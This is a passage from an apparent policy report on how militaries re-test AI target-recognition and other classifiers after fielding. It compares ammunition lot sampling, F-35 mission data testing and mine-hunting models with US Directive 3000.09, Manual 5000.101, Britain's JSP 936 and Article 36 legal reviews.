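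Outsiders have not been able to settle these points. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the military was using in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. Its news release *Gaza* said the military had not answered detailed questions sent on 13 May. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, judged that the evidence pointed to more concern with speed than with accuracy, but cautioned that nobody could fully assess the reported claims without access to the IDF's systems. In 2026, the AI Incident Database's *Incident 672* still listed the accuracy of the targeting and the degree of human control as disputed.

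## Where checks in service are routine: ammunition, F-35 threat files and Navy mine-hunting models

The officers who described Lavender mentioned one accuracy check. The US Army, by contrast, keeps checking its ammunition throughout storage, because explosives and propellants deteriorate and a shell that passed its first test may fail years later. The Pentagon also tests new versions of the files that F-35 fighters use to recognise radars, although with less money and equipment than its own test office wanted. The Navy's mine-hunting models and Ukraine's drone models are more like the systems in the earlier sections because they use machine learning. They attract attention mostly for how quickly they are updated, and those updates may or may not include a test.

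### Ammunition: a sample from each lot

The Army tracks ammunition by lot, a batch from the same production run. Inspectors judge each lot by a sample, because the Army doesn't have the staff to inspect every round and test-firing them all would use them up.

The rules come from a U.S. Army regulation, *Ammunition Stockpile Reliability Program* (2009), which assigned "cradle to grave" responsibility for monitoring ammunition's performance, reliability and safety. The Army replaced that edition with a new one in 2016, according to GlobalSpec, a catalogue of standards. An Army training text, *The Ammunition Stockpile Reliability Program*, explains that the programme covers shells, rockets and guided missiles, while nuclear weapons have a separate programme.

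A specialist in ammunition surveillance directs the choice of samples, which must represent the whole lot. Trained inspectors examine them for damage and defects. For other tests, including firing, samples go to a test site or laboratory. Written bulletins specify how many items to test, which equipment and methods to use, what data to record, and the criteria for accepting the lot. A tester who relaxed the standard after a disappointing result would be departing from a written rule.

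The U.S. Army's *Sample Inspection*, from the same training material, lists four possible consequences of the results: the lot may need maintenance, it may need disposal, units may have to use it before other lots, or the Army may restrict its use. A check of a classifier counts as revalidation when it leads to a similar decision to keep, restrict, correct or withdraw the classifier.

For critical defects, the most serious kind, the rule is strict. Inspectors accept the lot if they find none in the sample and reject it if they find one. If a share $p$ of the rounds has such a defect and the inspectors draw $n$ rounds at random from a large lot, the chance that the lot passes is

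$$(1-p)^n.$$

The table gives this chance for three invented sample sizes.

| Share of rounds with a critical defect | 30 rounds sampled | 100 rounds sampled | 300 rounds sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 74% | 37% | 5% |
| 5% | 21% | 0.6% | Under 0.1% |
| 10% | 4% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

A sample of 30 rounds with no defects is good evidence that fewer than one round in ten is defective, but very weak evidence that fewer than one in a hundred is. The Army's sample sizes vary with the type of ammunition, storage and inspection.

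A critical defect can also lead inspectors to reject more than the lot they are testing. If the ammunition has been through a process such as repair, they normally reject everything processed since the last accepted check, though the rule allows exceptions. A force could apply the same reasoning to a classifier. If the classifier passed a check in January and failed the next one in March, every label it produced in between would be suspect, including those already stored in target records.

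Record-keeping helps keep ammunition checks going. The U.S. Army's *SB 742-1*, a bulletin on ammunition surveillance, requires a record card for each lot, and inspectors use earlier results to set the date of the next inspection. The National Archives' *Request for Records Disposition Authority* describes a system that pools the Army's test-firing results from 1996 onwards, which staff at different test sites can add to and consult. Testers can therefore compare a lot with its earlier results, a comparison that Maven's public figures are too scattered to allow.

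The Army runs these checks through its own depots, specialists and test sites, and presumably pays for them. Saito (2020), in *JMC's Behind-the-Scene Heroes Ensure Quality Munitions through the Ammunition Stockpile Reliability Program*, credits the quality engineers of the Joint Munitions Command. The bulletins set the criteria, and the command in charge of that type of ammunition decides what happens to at least some rejected lots. The test itself shows whether a fuze works, so the ground truth doesn't depend on an enemy's cooperation.

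### What carries over to a classifier

For some inspections, ammunition inspectors reseal the sample and inspect the same items again next time. This works because the sample is stored with the rest of the lot and ages with it. Reusing stored images to test a classifier would be a mistake, because the images don't change with conditions at the front and so produce the stale results described earlier.

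A classifier also has no obvious equivalent to an ammunition lot. The closest is a set of conditions in which one test result should hold, such as one model version used with one sensor over farmland in summer. A new sensor or a move into a city would start a new lot with no test history.

The zero-defect rule doesn't carry over either, because even a good classifier makes mistakes, but testers could set an acceptable number of errors in advance. Suppose they check the earlier example, a model that was right 90% of the time in its initial test, on 86 verified, independent cases and restrict it if it gets 14 or more wrong. A model that is still 90% accurate would fail about 5% of the time by chance, while one that had dropped to 80% would fail about 84% of the time. The arithmetic is no harder than for shells, but verified cases are harder to get than shells, which an inspector can take from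 storage.

### How the F-35 recognises a radar

The F-35's sensors rely on a set of files, called a mission data load, to determine what to search for and how to identify what they detect, including enemy and friendly radars. In a simplified, invented example, a file lists a missile battery's radar as sending a pulse every 500 microseconds. If the enemy changes the interval to 700 microseconds, the signal no longer matches the entry. The aircraft may then report an unknown radar or identify the signal as coming from a different one, even though the aircraft and its files have not changed.

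The F-35 threat files contain parameters that engineers can read and correct, so they resemble Patriot's classification criteria more than a neural network. But they can go out of date for the same reason a learned classifier can.

The US Reprogramming Laboratory at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida writes the loads, one for each major region where the F-35 might fight and another for operational tests and training. New intelligence about an enemy's equipment can require a new version. In the laboratory, testers use signal generators to imitate radars and check whether F-35 equipment identifies the signals correctly. Test aircraft then fly with the load. A user in the aviation forum thread *This really is a turkey isn't it?* reposted an old report by DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office. According to the report, an Air Force operational test unit with some Navy staff carried out both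 the laboratory and the flight tests, and DOT&E approved the unit's plans.

Ground truth is easy to establish here because the testers generate the signal and so know which radar it imitates. They can also repeat the same signal after every change to the files. However, these tests show only how the aircraft responds to the signals the testers chose. If intelligence about the enemy's radar is wrong or out of date, the files can pass every test and still fail in combat.

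Ammunition inspections follow a calendar, but new intelligence or new aircraft software usually prompts work on a mission data load. That is sensible as long as someone notices the change. If the enemy alters a radar and no one detects it, the old load stays in use unchecked. A fixed inspection date would at least make someone ask when analysts last confirmed each entry, though it wouldn't reveal the new signal by itself.

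### A laboratory too small for the job

DOT&E's reports show that having a laboratory and a procedure didn't guarantee thorough tests. In 2017, DOT&E wrote that the laboratory still had cumbersome software and outdated or incomplete hardware, and that it would probably need 12 to 15 months to deliver a fully verified load for the F-35's initial operational test. DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* article for fiscal year 2018 found that the laboratory could produce working loads but couldn't fully test them under demanding conditions. A year later, DOT&E reported that the formal start of the operational test had been delayed while the test teams waited for the final aircraft software and its mission data.

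The most detailed public account is from fiscal year 2020. The laboratory's capacity depends partly on the number of high-fidelity channels in its signal generators. In 2019 each of its two test lines went from three channels to eight, which DOT&E considered a substantial improvement. But the F-35 Joint Program Office, which runs the programme, had recommended 16 to 20 in a 2014 study. With too few channels, testers can presumably still check whether the aircraft recognises a radar on its own, but not whether it can pick that radar out of the crowded signals around a well-defended target. Testing a vehicle detector only on open ground would leave a similar gap. Some equipment also couldn't feed signals to the sensors as they would arrive in the open air.

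Flight tests could have exposed errors that the laboratory missed, but the Joint Program Office had recently reduced or eliminated the money for flight-testing new loads. That left only laboratory tests, which DOT&E called inadequate. The office could stop the flights because it paid for them. DOT&E oversaw the tests and could approve a plan and report to Congress that the tests were too weak, but neither power provided money for flights.

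The workload was growing at the same time. The programme planned to issue new aircraft software every six months, and older aircraft with different processors and electronic equipment would need support for years. In a hypothetical case with six regions and three aircraft configurations, each software release could need as many as 18 operational loads. DOT&E found no adequate plan for supporting all the configurations. It also found that mission data updates usually took longer than the six months allowed, and that the final package of software and data received "minimal, if any, testing" before it went to units. Operational testers and combat units then found significant problems.

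The programme did sometimes act on test results. In 2020, it and the armed services decided not to release one version of the aircraft's software because of serious unresolved deficiencies. They had released an earlier version after six months of tests, but combat units found multiple faults in it, so the programme had to develop another.

### What the public reports stopped covering

DOT&E dropped its long section on mission data after the fiscal 2020 report. Its reports for fiscal 2021, 2022 and 2023 mention the laboratory in connection with cybersecurity tests. In fiscal 2024, testers began a new assessment of the laboratory's resistance to cyberattack, and DOT&E expected it to continue into the next year. Such an assessment can show whether an intruder could tamper with the files, but not whether they identify radars correctly.

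The article *F-35 Lightning II* in DOT&E's March 2026 report doesn't mention mission data or the laboratory. The laboratory may have received the equipment it needed, or the shortage may have continued without being publicly reported. Flight tests of new loads may also have resumed.

The fuller record may be in restricted documents. DOT&E's *FY 2021 Annual Report* has a controlled version that requires a government access card. Defense News' *Full weapons tester report highlights F-35 availability, software problems* describes a passage, missing from a public version, about an air-to-air missile. In that passage, testers recorded that functions that had worked in earlier software broke when developers added another weapon.

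The March 2026 article does give evidence about repeated tests of the aircraft's software as a whole. Operational testers wrote 17 deficiency reports on one version during fiscal year 2025, six of them for faults in the most severe category. Many of the 17 reports concerned functions that had worked in earlier versions. DOT&E took this as a sign of inadequate regression testing, which repeats old tests after a change to check that nothing has broken. A classifier also needs this kind of testing after it is retrained.

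The test team had some power to act on such findings. In February 2024 it issued a stop-test order for this software because of critical faults and poor stability, and allowed limited tests to resume only in October. Dedicated operational tests began in September 2025, nearly four years after the software's first test flight. During those years, test squadrons kept flying unfinished versions to help the developers. These flights produced useful fault reports, but DOT&E said it couldn't judge from them how effective the software would be in combat.

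Routine records from operational units did not fill the gap. Pilots sometimes have to reset the aircraft's mission systems in flight, but the maintenance system doesn't log these resets automatically, and pilots often don't report them. DOT&E wrote in its fiscal 2024 report that only the contractor's engineers had tools that could identify them. So even a simple count of these resets was incomplete, on a fighter with more than 800 aircraft delivered to American forces.

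### Testing against an enemy that isn't there

In flight tests, emulators transmit signals like those of enemy air-defence radars for the aircraft to detect, but test ranges don't have enough emulators. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources*, also from March 2026, calls for more emitters, and more types, to create realistically crowded conditions, and for mobile instruments that record "truth data" on the signals present in a test. Without this record, analysts may not be able to tell whether the aircraft missed a signal or the signal never reached it.

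Models of enemy radars are scarce as well. Recent programmes for electronic warfare equipment on ships had only two models that the intelligence agencies had validated. A laboratory could test the equipment against those two every month and still learn little about how it performs against other radars.

To test against the densest defences, the Pentagon uses the Joint Simulation Environment, where pilots sit in cockpits and fly against simulated aircraft and missile batteries. DOT&E called it the only adequate place to evaluate the F-35 other than combat against a major power. The test team flew 64 trials there in September 2023, six years after the simulator was first due. The simulator still had 65 known deficiencies, but DOT&E examined the workarounds and judged the trials adequate.

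Engineers also have to keep comparing a simulator's results with real flights, or it may give misleading answers about the aircraft. In 2020, DOT&E found that the programme was doing little to collect flight data for this purpose when it planned tests of each software release. By March 2026, engineers were adding a newer model of the F-35 to the simulator and planned to have it accredited in early fiscal year 2027, about five years after the first test flight of the software it represents. DOT&E forecast that there wouldn't be enough suitable test aircraft to fly in realistic formations, so real flights couldn't easily replace the simulator.

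DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) proposes using more data from later in a system's life, including data from units that use early versions in operations. DOT&E also plans to work with industry to build diagnostics into software so that faults show up sooner. Both could make checks after fielding cheaper, although a diagnostic alone can't show whether an aircraft identified a radar correctly.

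### Faster updates for mine-hunting models

Project AMMO applies the idea of regular reissue to machine-learning models. The Navy runs it with the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon organisation that brings commercial technology into the armed forces. Underwater vehicles search for mines with sonar, and a model trained on data from flat sand may do badly on a seabed covered with rocks or scrap metal. The project is meant to let staff monitor the models, retrain them on newer data and return them to the vehicles much faster than before.

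Shorter update times help because a crew that finds a fault can't do much about it if a corrected model takes months to arrive. But the new model may be worse than the old one, and monitoring alone may not reveal that. If a vehicle suddenly reports twice as many mine-like objects, the model may be failing or the vehicle may have entered a minefield.

The Navy can check its mine-hunting models' alarms more easily than most forces can check theirs, because a mine on the seabed generally stays where it is. A diver or a vehicle with a camera can go back and see whether the sonar detected a real mine. To estimate how many mines the model misses, the Navy can lay dummies in known positions. If a vehicle found 45 of 50, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from about 79% to 96%. The result would apply only to similar dummies on a similar seabed, and a clean dummy may be easier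 to recognise than a mine that has been under water for years.

Engineers will want to retrain the models on the verified objects, because they are the best examples available, but some have to stay out of the training data so that testers can use them. Public money pays for both retraining and testing, through the Navy and the Defense Innovation Unit. Because the Navy owns the vehicles, it can presumably refuse a new version of a model, but it would need a test result to justify refusing.

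### Ukraine's drone models and the cost of testing every version

Ukrainian developers often retrain the vision models on their drones as the vehicles, camouflage and seasons at the front change. That doesn't by itself show that anyone tests each version on verified cases before units fly with it.

The drones produce some evidence about what they hit. A drone that flies into its target films it from very close before the picture cuts out, and a second drone may film the result. This footage is often better evidence than a wreck, but it leaves out missed targets, and jamming can cut it off when it would be most useful.

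The state, foreign governments and private donors all fund Ukrainian drones, and many manufacturers make them, so control over versions may be looser than for the F-35. A unit can stop using a model that performs badly, but other units may keep flying with it unless somebody collects the results and warns them.

A developer that released a new model each week and tested each one from scratch on 86 fresh cases would need 4,472 verified cases a year for a single set of conditions. Comparing two versions takes far fewer. Suppose the old and new models both label the same 200 images of vehicles and disagree on 30. Testers need to establish the truth only for those 30, because wherever the models agree, they are either both right or both wrong. If the new model is right on 22 of the 30 and the old one on the other 8, the new one is very probably better. If the two were equally good, a split at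 least that uneven would occur by chance less than 2% of the time.

This would be quick enough for a weekly release, and it would catch many of the updates that make a model worse. But a commander still wouldn't know how accurate the new model is. If the enemy had covered its rocket launchers so that both versions labelled them as lorries, the labels would match, and none of those images would be among the 30 that people checked.

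## What American and British rules require after fielding

The Army's ammunition inspectors follow written rules that set the sample, the pass mark and what can happen to a failed lot. The Pentagon has no such public rule for classifiers. Its binding policies require monitoring of fielded systems and treat a changed environment as a possible reason to test again. But they set no interval between tests and leave most decisions to the organisation that owns the system.

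### Binding rules and optional guidance

Some Pentagon documents are more binding than others. Slides from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre for cybersecurity and information systems, explain that instructions and manuals state what test staff must do, while guidebooks describe how. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a review by the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, left guidance out of its assessment because following it is generally optional.

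The two binding documents that matter most for target recognition are Directive 3000.09, which governs autonomy in weapons, and Manual 5000.101, which governs the operational testing of AI. The Pentagon's 2025 guidebook on developmental testing and the test guidance from its chief AI office are advisory.

### Directive 3000.09: changes to a weapon and changes around it

The Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human input once activated. It also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected, even if software finds and identifies the possible targets. "Fielding" means any operational use, even of a prototype, so calling a weapon experimental does not exempt it from the rules if a service uses it in operations.

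The clearest trigger for a new test is a change to the weapon. After the initial operational test, the directive requires "appropriate" testing of any further change to make sure that critical safety features have not degraded. A retrained classifier is plainly a change, but the directive doesn't define critical safety features, so it is uncertain whether the accuracy of the classifier's labels counts as one. A service might test whether a drone with a new model still obeys the abort command, but not how often the model mistakes a lorry for a launcher.

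The operational test office, DOT&E, can order more thorough testing when a change creates a new "operating state", which roughly means a new mode. Giving a drone a mode for chasing moving vehicles would qualify. Retraining the drone's network would probably change its mistakes but not its modes, so it might not qualify.

Under a separate clause, the military service or agency that owns a weapon must arrange monitoring to identify when changes to the design or the "operational environment" call for more testing, in coordination with DOT&E and the under secretary for research and engineering. This is the closest the Pentagon comes to requiring ongoing validation of weapons. But the clause doesn't specify what to measure, how large a change has to be to require a test, or how soon the test must follow. A service could arguably comply by watching for unusual images, without ever checking the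 system's labels against ground truth.

The monitoring also has a narrow purpose. It should give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will keep avoiding unintended engagements and resisting interference by outsiders. If new netting made the model miss half of the enemy's vehicles, as in the earlier example, someone who monitored only for attacks on the wrong objects would have little reason to order a test.

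Commanders have their own duty to use these weapons in a manner consistent with their testing and certification. If a classifier had passed its tests only over farmland, a careful commander might keep it out of towns. This precaution protects people only if the commander knows what the tests covered.

The directive does not require retesting simply because time has passed. It calls for periodic review of training, tactics and doctrine, but not of test results. It does not specify who must receive the result of a later test or require anyone to restrict a weapon that fails. It does adopt the Pentagon's AI principles, which call for the ability to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways but do not require anyone to use that ability.

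### The senior review and its exemptions

Most fully autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. Before fielding, the officials must verify that a regime is in place to monitor changes in the environment, data inputs and use. A new camera, for example, could count as a change in data inputs. The directive doesn't require the officials to review what the monitoring later finds.

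They do have to review a modified version if its algorithms, missions, operational environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those of the approved one. This list matches the causes of distribution shift fairly well, but it applies only to modified versions of a weapon, and to the environments and countermeasures that planners intend or expect. If the enemy invents an unexpected form of camouflage, the weapon itself has not been modified, so it does not come up for review unless somebody notices the change and declares it.

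The review does not apply to semi-autonomous weapons, or to operator-supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. Patriot in automatic mode seems to fall under this second exemption, at least when it defends a base against missiles. Exempt weapons must still meet the general testing and monitoring requirements.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. This waiver doesn't apply to the general testing and monitoring clauses, and it is separate from the waivers under the Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy.

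Suppose the Army tests an attack drone over farmland in summer, then fields it. Its classifier marks possible tanks for an operator. In January, a unit takes the drone to a snow-covered town. Nobody has altered the software, so the clause on changes to the weapon doesn't apply. The operator picks each target, so no senior review is required. Only the monitoring clause applies, and it requires the Army to have some way of noticing that snow and buildings may call for another test. If Army staff decide that the summer results are good enough, they have probably complied.

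### A revision due in September 2026

In June 2026, President Trump directed the armed forces to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). A presidential memorandum from early that month gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, Formosa Deportiva's Spanish version of a Bloomberg report. In mid-August, *DoW Issuances*, the official list of directives from the Department of War (the Pentagon's newer name), still showed the policy's January 2023 text with no recorded changes. The monitoring clause was therefore in force at least until then, though the update could change it.

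The definitions may matter as much as the test clauses, because they determine which weapons need the senior review. Tan (2026) argues for an update in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* and describes a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

The Pentagon had already revised its targeting doctrine in April, without publishing it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, an English version of the Bloomberg report, quotes the doctrine as envisaging "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring." Under the 2023 directive, a weapon that selected and attacked targets in this way would count as autonomous even if a person could stop it, and it would need the senior review unless it was exempt.

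### Manual 5000.101: the programme manager sets the triggers

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires considerably more. Operational testing of AI must continue while units use the system and keep pace with developers' changes to the model. DOT&E issued the manual, which took effect on 9 December 2024.

The programme manager, who runs the purchase and upkeep of a system, must write a plan for the period after deployment that includes "the criteria that will trigger" operational tests and performance reports. The overall test strategy must include a plan for monitoring changes in design or environment, and must list the measures that testers will have to re-evaluate because of new sensors, new data or a changing threat. Test organisations must make it possible to detect data drift in good time. Under the manual, a changed environment can therefore trigger a test,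 but only as the programme's own plan provides.

That gives the manager a lot of freedom. Two programmes could start with models that are each right 90% of the time. One manager might promise a full re-test if accuracy in a monthly sample falls below 85%, and the other if it falls below 70%. If accuracy then drops to 80% in both, only the first programme has to re-test, although both have followed the manual. A manager could also choose a calendar date as a trigger, but the manual doesn't require one.

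Managers have a reason to prefer loose criteria, since a failed test may bring delay and expense. DOT&E can object to such criteria, but only in programmes on its oversight list, which must submit their test documents for its review and approval.

The manual deals well with stale test data. Testers must keep an independent set of examples hidden from the developers. The set must include examples unlike the training data, and it should grow over time. The manual also suggests measuring how closely the set resembles the conditions where the system will be used. Such a set would have been useful for the model General Simpson described, which was used with a new sensor and at a new angle. Testers would still need someone to establish what each new image shows, and the manual gives no method for doing that in a war.

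The manual is weaker on confidence scores. It lists accuracy, precision and recall as measures, but not calibration, though programmes may add others. It also calls for testers to evaluate whether users have confidence in the system, but this concerns users' trust rather than the model's scores. A programme could therefore satisfy these provisions without testing those scores.

The manual does not require a commander to stop using a model that fails a later test. It does direct test organisations to support automatic alerts, ways of disengaging a system, and a return to an earlier version or a safer mode. Returning to an earlier version works well when an update has broken something, but it may not help a model that has begun to fail because of snow, since the earlier version probably had no more snow in its training data.

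Test organisations report their results under a broader rule, Instruction 5000.98, and the manual doesn't require anyone to publish them. Both documents appeared to be in force in 2026. In March, a DOT&E web page, the Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information*, still presented the instruction and its five manuals, including the one on AI. A newer issuance from the Department of War also cites the instruction as a rule testers must follow.

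### Which systems fall outside

Directive 3000.09 excludes unarmed platforms and anything that isn't a weapon system. It takes its definition of "weapon system" from a separate military dictionary and doesn't explain how to treat software that feeds targets to many weapons. The manual applies to nearly any AI system the Pentagon buys, armed or not. But it excludes generative AI, which includes language models, until DOT&E has developed suitable test procedures.

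The table applies a plain reading of the two texts to some of the systems described so far. It assumes that the vision and sonar models were trained on labelled examples and that the Pentagon bought them through its normal acquisition system.

| System | Directive: testing and monitoring | Directive: senior review | Manual 5000.101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack drone that selects its own targets | Yes | Yes | Yes |
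| Attack drone with a vision model, whose operator selects each target | Yes | No | Yes |
| Unarmed reconnaissance drone with a vision model | No | No | Yes |
| Unarmed underwater vehicle that looks for mines | No | No | Yes |
| Vision models that put possible targets on a map | Probably not | No | Yes |
| Language model that suggests targets | Probably not | No | No |

The last row is the most troubling, because the language model that reportedly suggested targets in the war with Iran falls outside the operational test manual and probably outside the directive too. The gap may widen, since the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, announced in June 2026 that the Pentagon was building a network of AI agents to support commanders, including in targeting. NDTV doesn't report what kind of AI these agents use, but software sold as agents now usually relies on language models.

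DOT&E had a defensible reason for the exclusion. Some language model errors, such as leaving a crucial sentence out of a report, are harder to score than a classifier's wrong labels, which testers know how to count. But the Pentagon began using the models before the test procedures were ready.

A Pentagon official also told Bloomberg that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". If that is accurate, few of the AI systems now in use need the senior review, so the three officials who conduct it have checked the monitoring regimes of only a few.

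### Guidance that staff may ignore

The Pentagon's advice on developmental testing of AI is not yet a rule. The main text is the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). It is dated 27 February 2025 in the *Policies and Guides Change Log* of the DAU, the university that trains the Pentagon's acquisition staff. A companion guidebook from the Department of Defense (2025) covers autonomous systems and has a section on Directive 3000.09.

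The office responsible for the AI guidebook wants testing to continue after fielding. In May 2026 its web page still listed formally approved policy as "not yet available" and referred staff to the guidebook. The Department of Defense page says that test organisations need clear expectations to put the right resources in place. It also warns that more testing can raise costs and lengthen schedules.

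Cybersecurity testing is further along than AI testing. *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), a Department of War manual in force since 25 February 2026, assigns responsibilities and prescribes procedures. The Pentagon could therefore write a similar manual for AI, though it may be waiting for methods to settle.

In 2024 the chief AI office published a framework for test strategies and more detailed test guidance. Both are supplementary and lack the force of an instruction. The office's 2023 Responsible AI Toolkit has somewhat more weight, because Manual 5000.101 directs testers to fit their work into the life cycle the toolkit describes.

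### An invented targeting programme

In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) of Purdue University tried to find out how much these rules would help a team plan its re-tests properly. They invented a programme and followed it through the paperwork. Their "Targeting AI" combines optical images, radar and intercepted signals, and recommends targets to a person who makes the final decision. It runs on equipment near the front, where communications are poor. For comparison, they also invented an ordinary software program that plans fuel-efficient flights.

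They took both through the planning phase of the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main procedure for buying software. They divided the work into five episodes, such as obtaining data, designing tests and managing the system over its life. For each episode, they asked whether the official documents gave enough direction on data, testing, cybersecurity, life-cycle management and human oversight. Life-cycle management included monitoring, detecting drift, and deciding when a change in the data, model, code or operating conditions required a new authorisation.

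An answer was coded "explicit" if the documents gave a direct order, assigned a role, named a trigger for a decision or specified what a plan must contain. It was coded "partial" if they covered the matter too vaguely for different teams to handle it in the same way, and "absent" if they offered no meaningful guidance. The rules on data, for example, were coded "partial" because they would help the programme protect its data and negotiate the right to reuse them, but set no standard for label quality and didn't require data in a form ready for retraining.

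The pathway gave both programmes consistent support for delivering software in modules and for general cybersecurity, but weak direction or none on when to retrain a model and how to manage declining performance. Supplementary guidance helped in several areas but left important gaps. Lugo and Davis conclude that programme offices have to rely on their own, inconsistent interpretations.

The study's comparison with flight planning is useful because it helps separate problems specific to AI from the general vagueness of acquisition policy. However, the codes depend on two people's judgement. The study also covers only planning documents, so it can't show whether real programmes re-test their models.

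Lugo and Davis may understate how much the Pentagon requires. The main documents they list, from a search in November 2025, include the older Instruction 5000.89 on testing but not Instruction 5000.98, Manual 5000.101 or Directive 3000.09. The manual's order to write trigger criteria might well be rated "explicit", because it names the person responsible and what the plan must contain. The study is probably right that the rules are hard to use, since even a manager who found the manual would have to invent the criteria.

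### What Congress and its auditors have added

GAO's December 2025 review is mainly about speed. Its auditors compared the Pentagon's test policies with four practices of successful companies: involving testers early, testing in repeated cycles, using digital models of the product, and asking users for feedback throughout. They also visited three test organisations and looked at documents from eight weapons programmes.

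The policies for buying software and for urgent needs contained some of these practices, but those for major weapons and for rapid prototyping and fielding, which account for most of the money, largely lacked them. The Pentagon agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

None of the four practices requires re-testing a product after customers have it. Repeated testing during development could still make later checks cheaper, because the team would already have the tools and test data. GAO found that the key documents of the programmes it examined didn't reflect the missing practices either. If programmes rarely plan for more than policy requires, a manager is unlikely to schedule yearly re-tests unless ordered to.

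Congress has begun to set its own requirements. The defence act for fiscal 2025 calls for yearly reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Legislators can use these reports to ask how the weapons have performed since, but the reports don't cover software that only advises on targets. The act for fiscal 2026 orders the Pentagon to form a team to develop a common framework for assessing AI models, including those already in use. Whether this leads to repeated checks will depend on how the team writes the framework, because a single assessment of each model would amount to another initial test, done late.

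### Britain's JSP 936

Britain's main rule is Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), a policy on dependable AI that the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. Its first part is a directive that staff must follow. The policy applies to AI throughout British defence, including unarmed drones and software that only recommends targets. In the United States, the rules for those systems come largely from Manual 5000.101.

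JSP 936 sets duties for the whole life of a system, from planning to use. It also requires the main parts of the ministry to appoint senior officers responsible for AI, so an analyst who doubts a model has somebody to report to. But the policy expects effort in proportion to risk, and it doesn't appear to set one interval at which every team must measure accuracy again. A British team, like an American programme manager, therefore has a good deal of discretion over when to re-test.

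### Legal reviews when a weapon changes

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state to determine whether international law would prohibit using a new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. The duty applies when the state studies, develops, acquires or adopts one. Britain is a party to the protocol, but the United States and Israel are not. American policy requires legal reviews anyway, and Directive 3000.09 extends them to modifications of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

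Article 36 itself refers only to what is new, but the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, advises states to review a weapon again if they modify it after it has passed. Deciding what counts as a modification is harder when the weapon uses a neural network. Retraining changes the numbers inside the network and may change which objects the weapon will attack, but the weapon looks the same and has the same purpose. A lawyer could reasonably ask for a new review after a large change in behaviour and not after a small one, but would need a test result to know which had occurred.

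Article 36 reviews are poorly suited to distribution shift. Suppose lawyers approve a weapon partly because its classifier mistakes only 2% of buses for military lorries. In snow, the figure rises to 10%. The weapon and the law haven't changed, but the error rate the lawyers relied on no longer holds. Article 36 doesn't explicitly require a state to reopen its review for that reason. Commanders must still take precautions to spare civilians during each attack, but they can hardly allow for an error rate that nobody has measured.

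Lawyers disagree on whether software that only advises on targets is a means or method of warfare. If a state decides that it isn't, the software may never get a first review.

### Signs of compliance

There is little public evidence that anyone follows these rules after fielding. The Pentagon doesn't appear to publish the trigger criteria that its programme managers write, or the number of models that have met them. States rarely publish their legal reviews. Some of this secrecy is sensible, because an enemy that knew a classifier did badly in snow could wait for snow before moving its forces.

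The best public test of compliance is Project Maven, whose vision models seem to fall under Manual 5000.101. The manual requires a plan for sustaining a system after deployment. Fourteen months after the manual took effect, the inspectors reported that NGA had no formal process for this. Their finding suggests a failure to comply but doesn't establish one, because they began their evaluation in 2024 and some of their evidence may be older than the manual.

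Even an established test procedure can fail in practice, as happened with the F-35's mission data. Programme managers writing their first trigger criteria for AI have much less precedent to draw on, and they need DOT&E to notice if the criteria are too loose.

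## The cut to the Pentagon's test office and the drive to field AI faster

On 27 May 2025, less than six months after Manual 5000.101 took effect, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to DOT&E, the office that wrote it. In January 2026 he issued an AI strategy that treats testing as a possible obstacle to fast adoption and gives a new board power to waive many of the Pentagon's own rules. The effect on oversight in general is fairly well documented, but it is much harder to tell whether either decision has changed how often anyone re-tests a fielded model.

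### Why Congress created the office

Congress created DOT&E in 1983, after several weapons had failed in combat or in tests. *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, an analysis by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), mentions the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in combat, and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. The Senate voted 91 to 5 to create the office, according to a letter to Hegseth from members of the armed services committees, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026). In 1986 Congress added live-fire testing, which measures how well a weapon destroys its target or how well a vehicle and its crew survive a hit.

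The U.S. Code's *Title 10 Armed Forces* makes the test office's director independent of the under secretaries for acquisition and for research. The military services must promptly send the director the results of all their operational tests, which should include any they run after fielding. The director can't take responsibility for developmental testing but can advise the people who run it.

### What the office can hold up

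The services carry out most operational tests themselves. DOT&E approves their plans, checks that the tests took place and evaluates the results. In fiscal year 2025, DOT&E approved 28 overall test strategies and 87 individual test plans, and rejected one of each because the programmes lacked the resources to validate their simulations. It often attached conditions to its approval, for example when a plan left out arctic or tropical climates.

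The office has most influence just before full production. As POGO explains, the Pentagon can't decide to build more than a small share of the planned weapons, often 10%, until Congress has DOT&E's report. DOT&E can therefore delay a weapon and embarrass its managers, but the defence secretary can still go ahead after a bad report, as happened with the F-35.

This influence is much weaker after fielding. The developer can send a retrained classifier to units as a software update, so there is no production run to delay. DOT&E can approve plans for later tests and report on the results, but it doesn't appear to have the power to make a unit stop using a fielded system.

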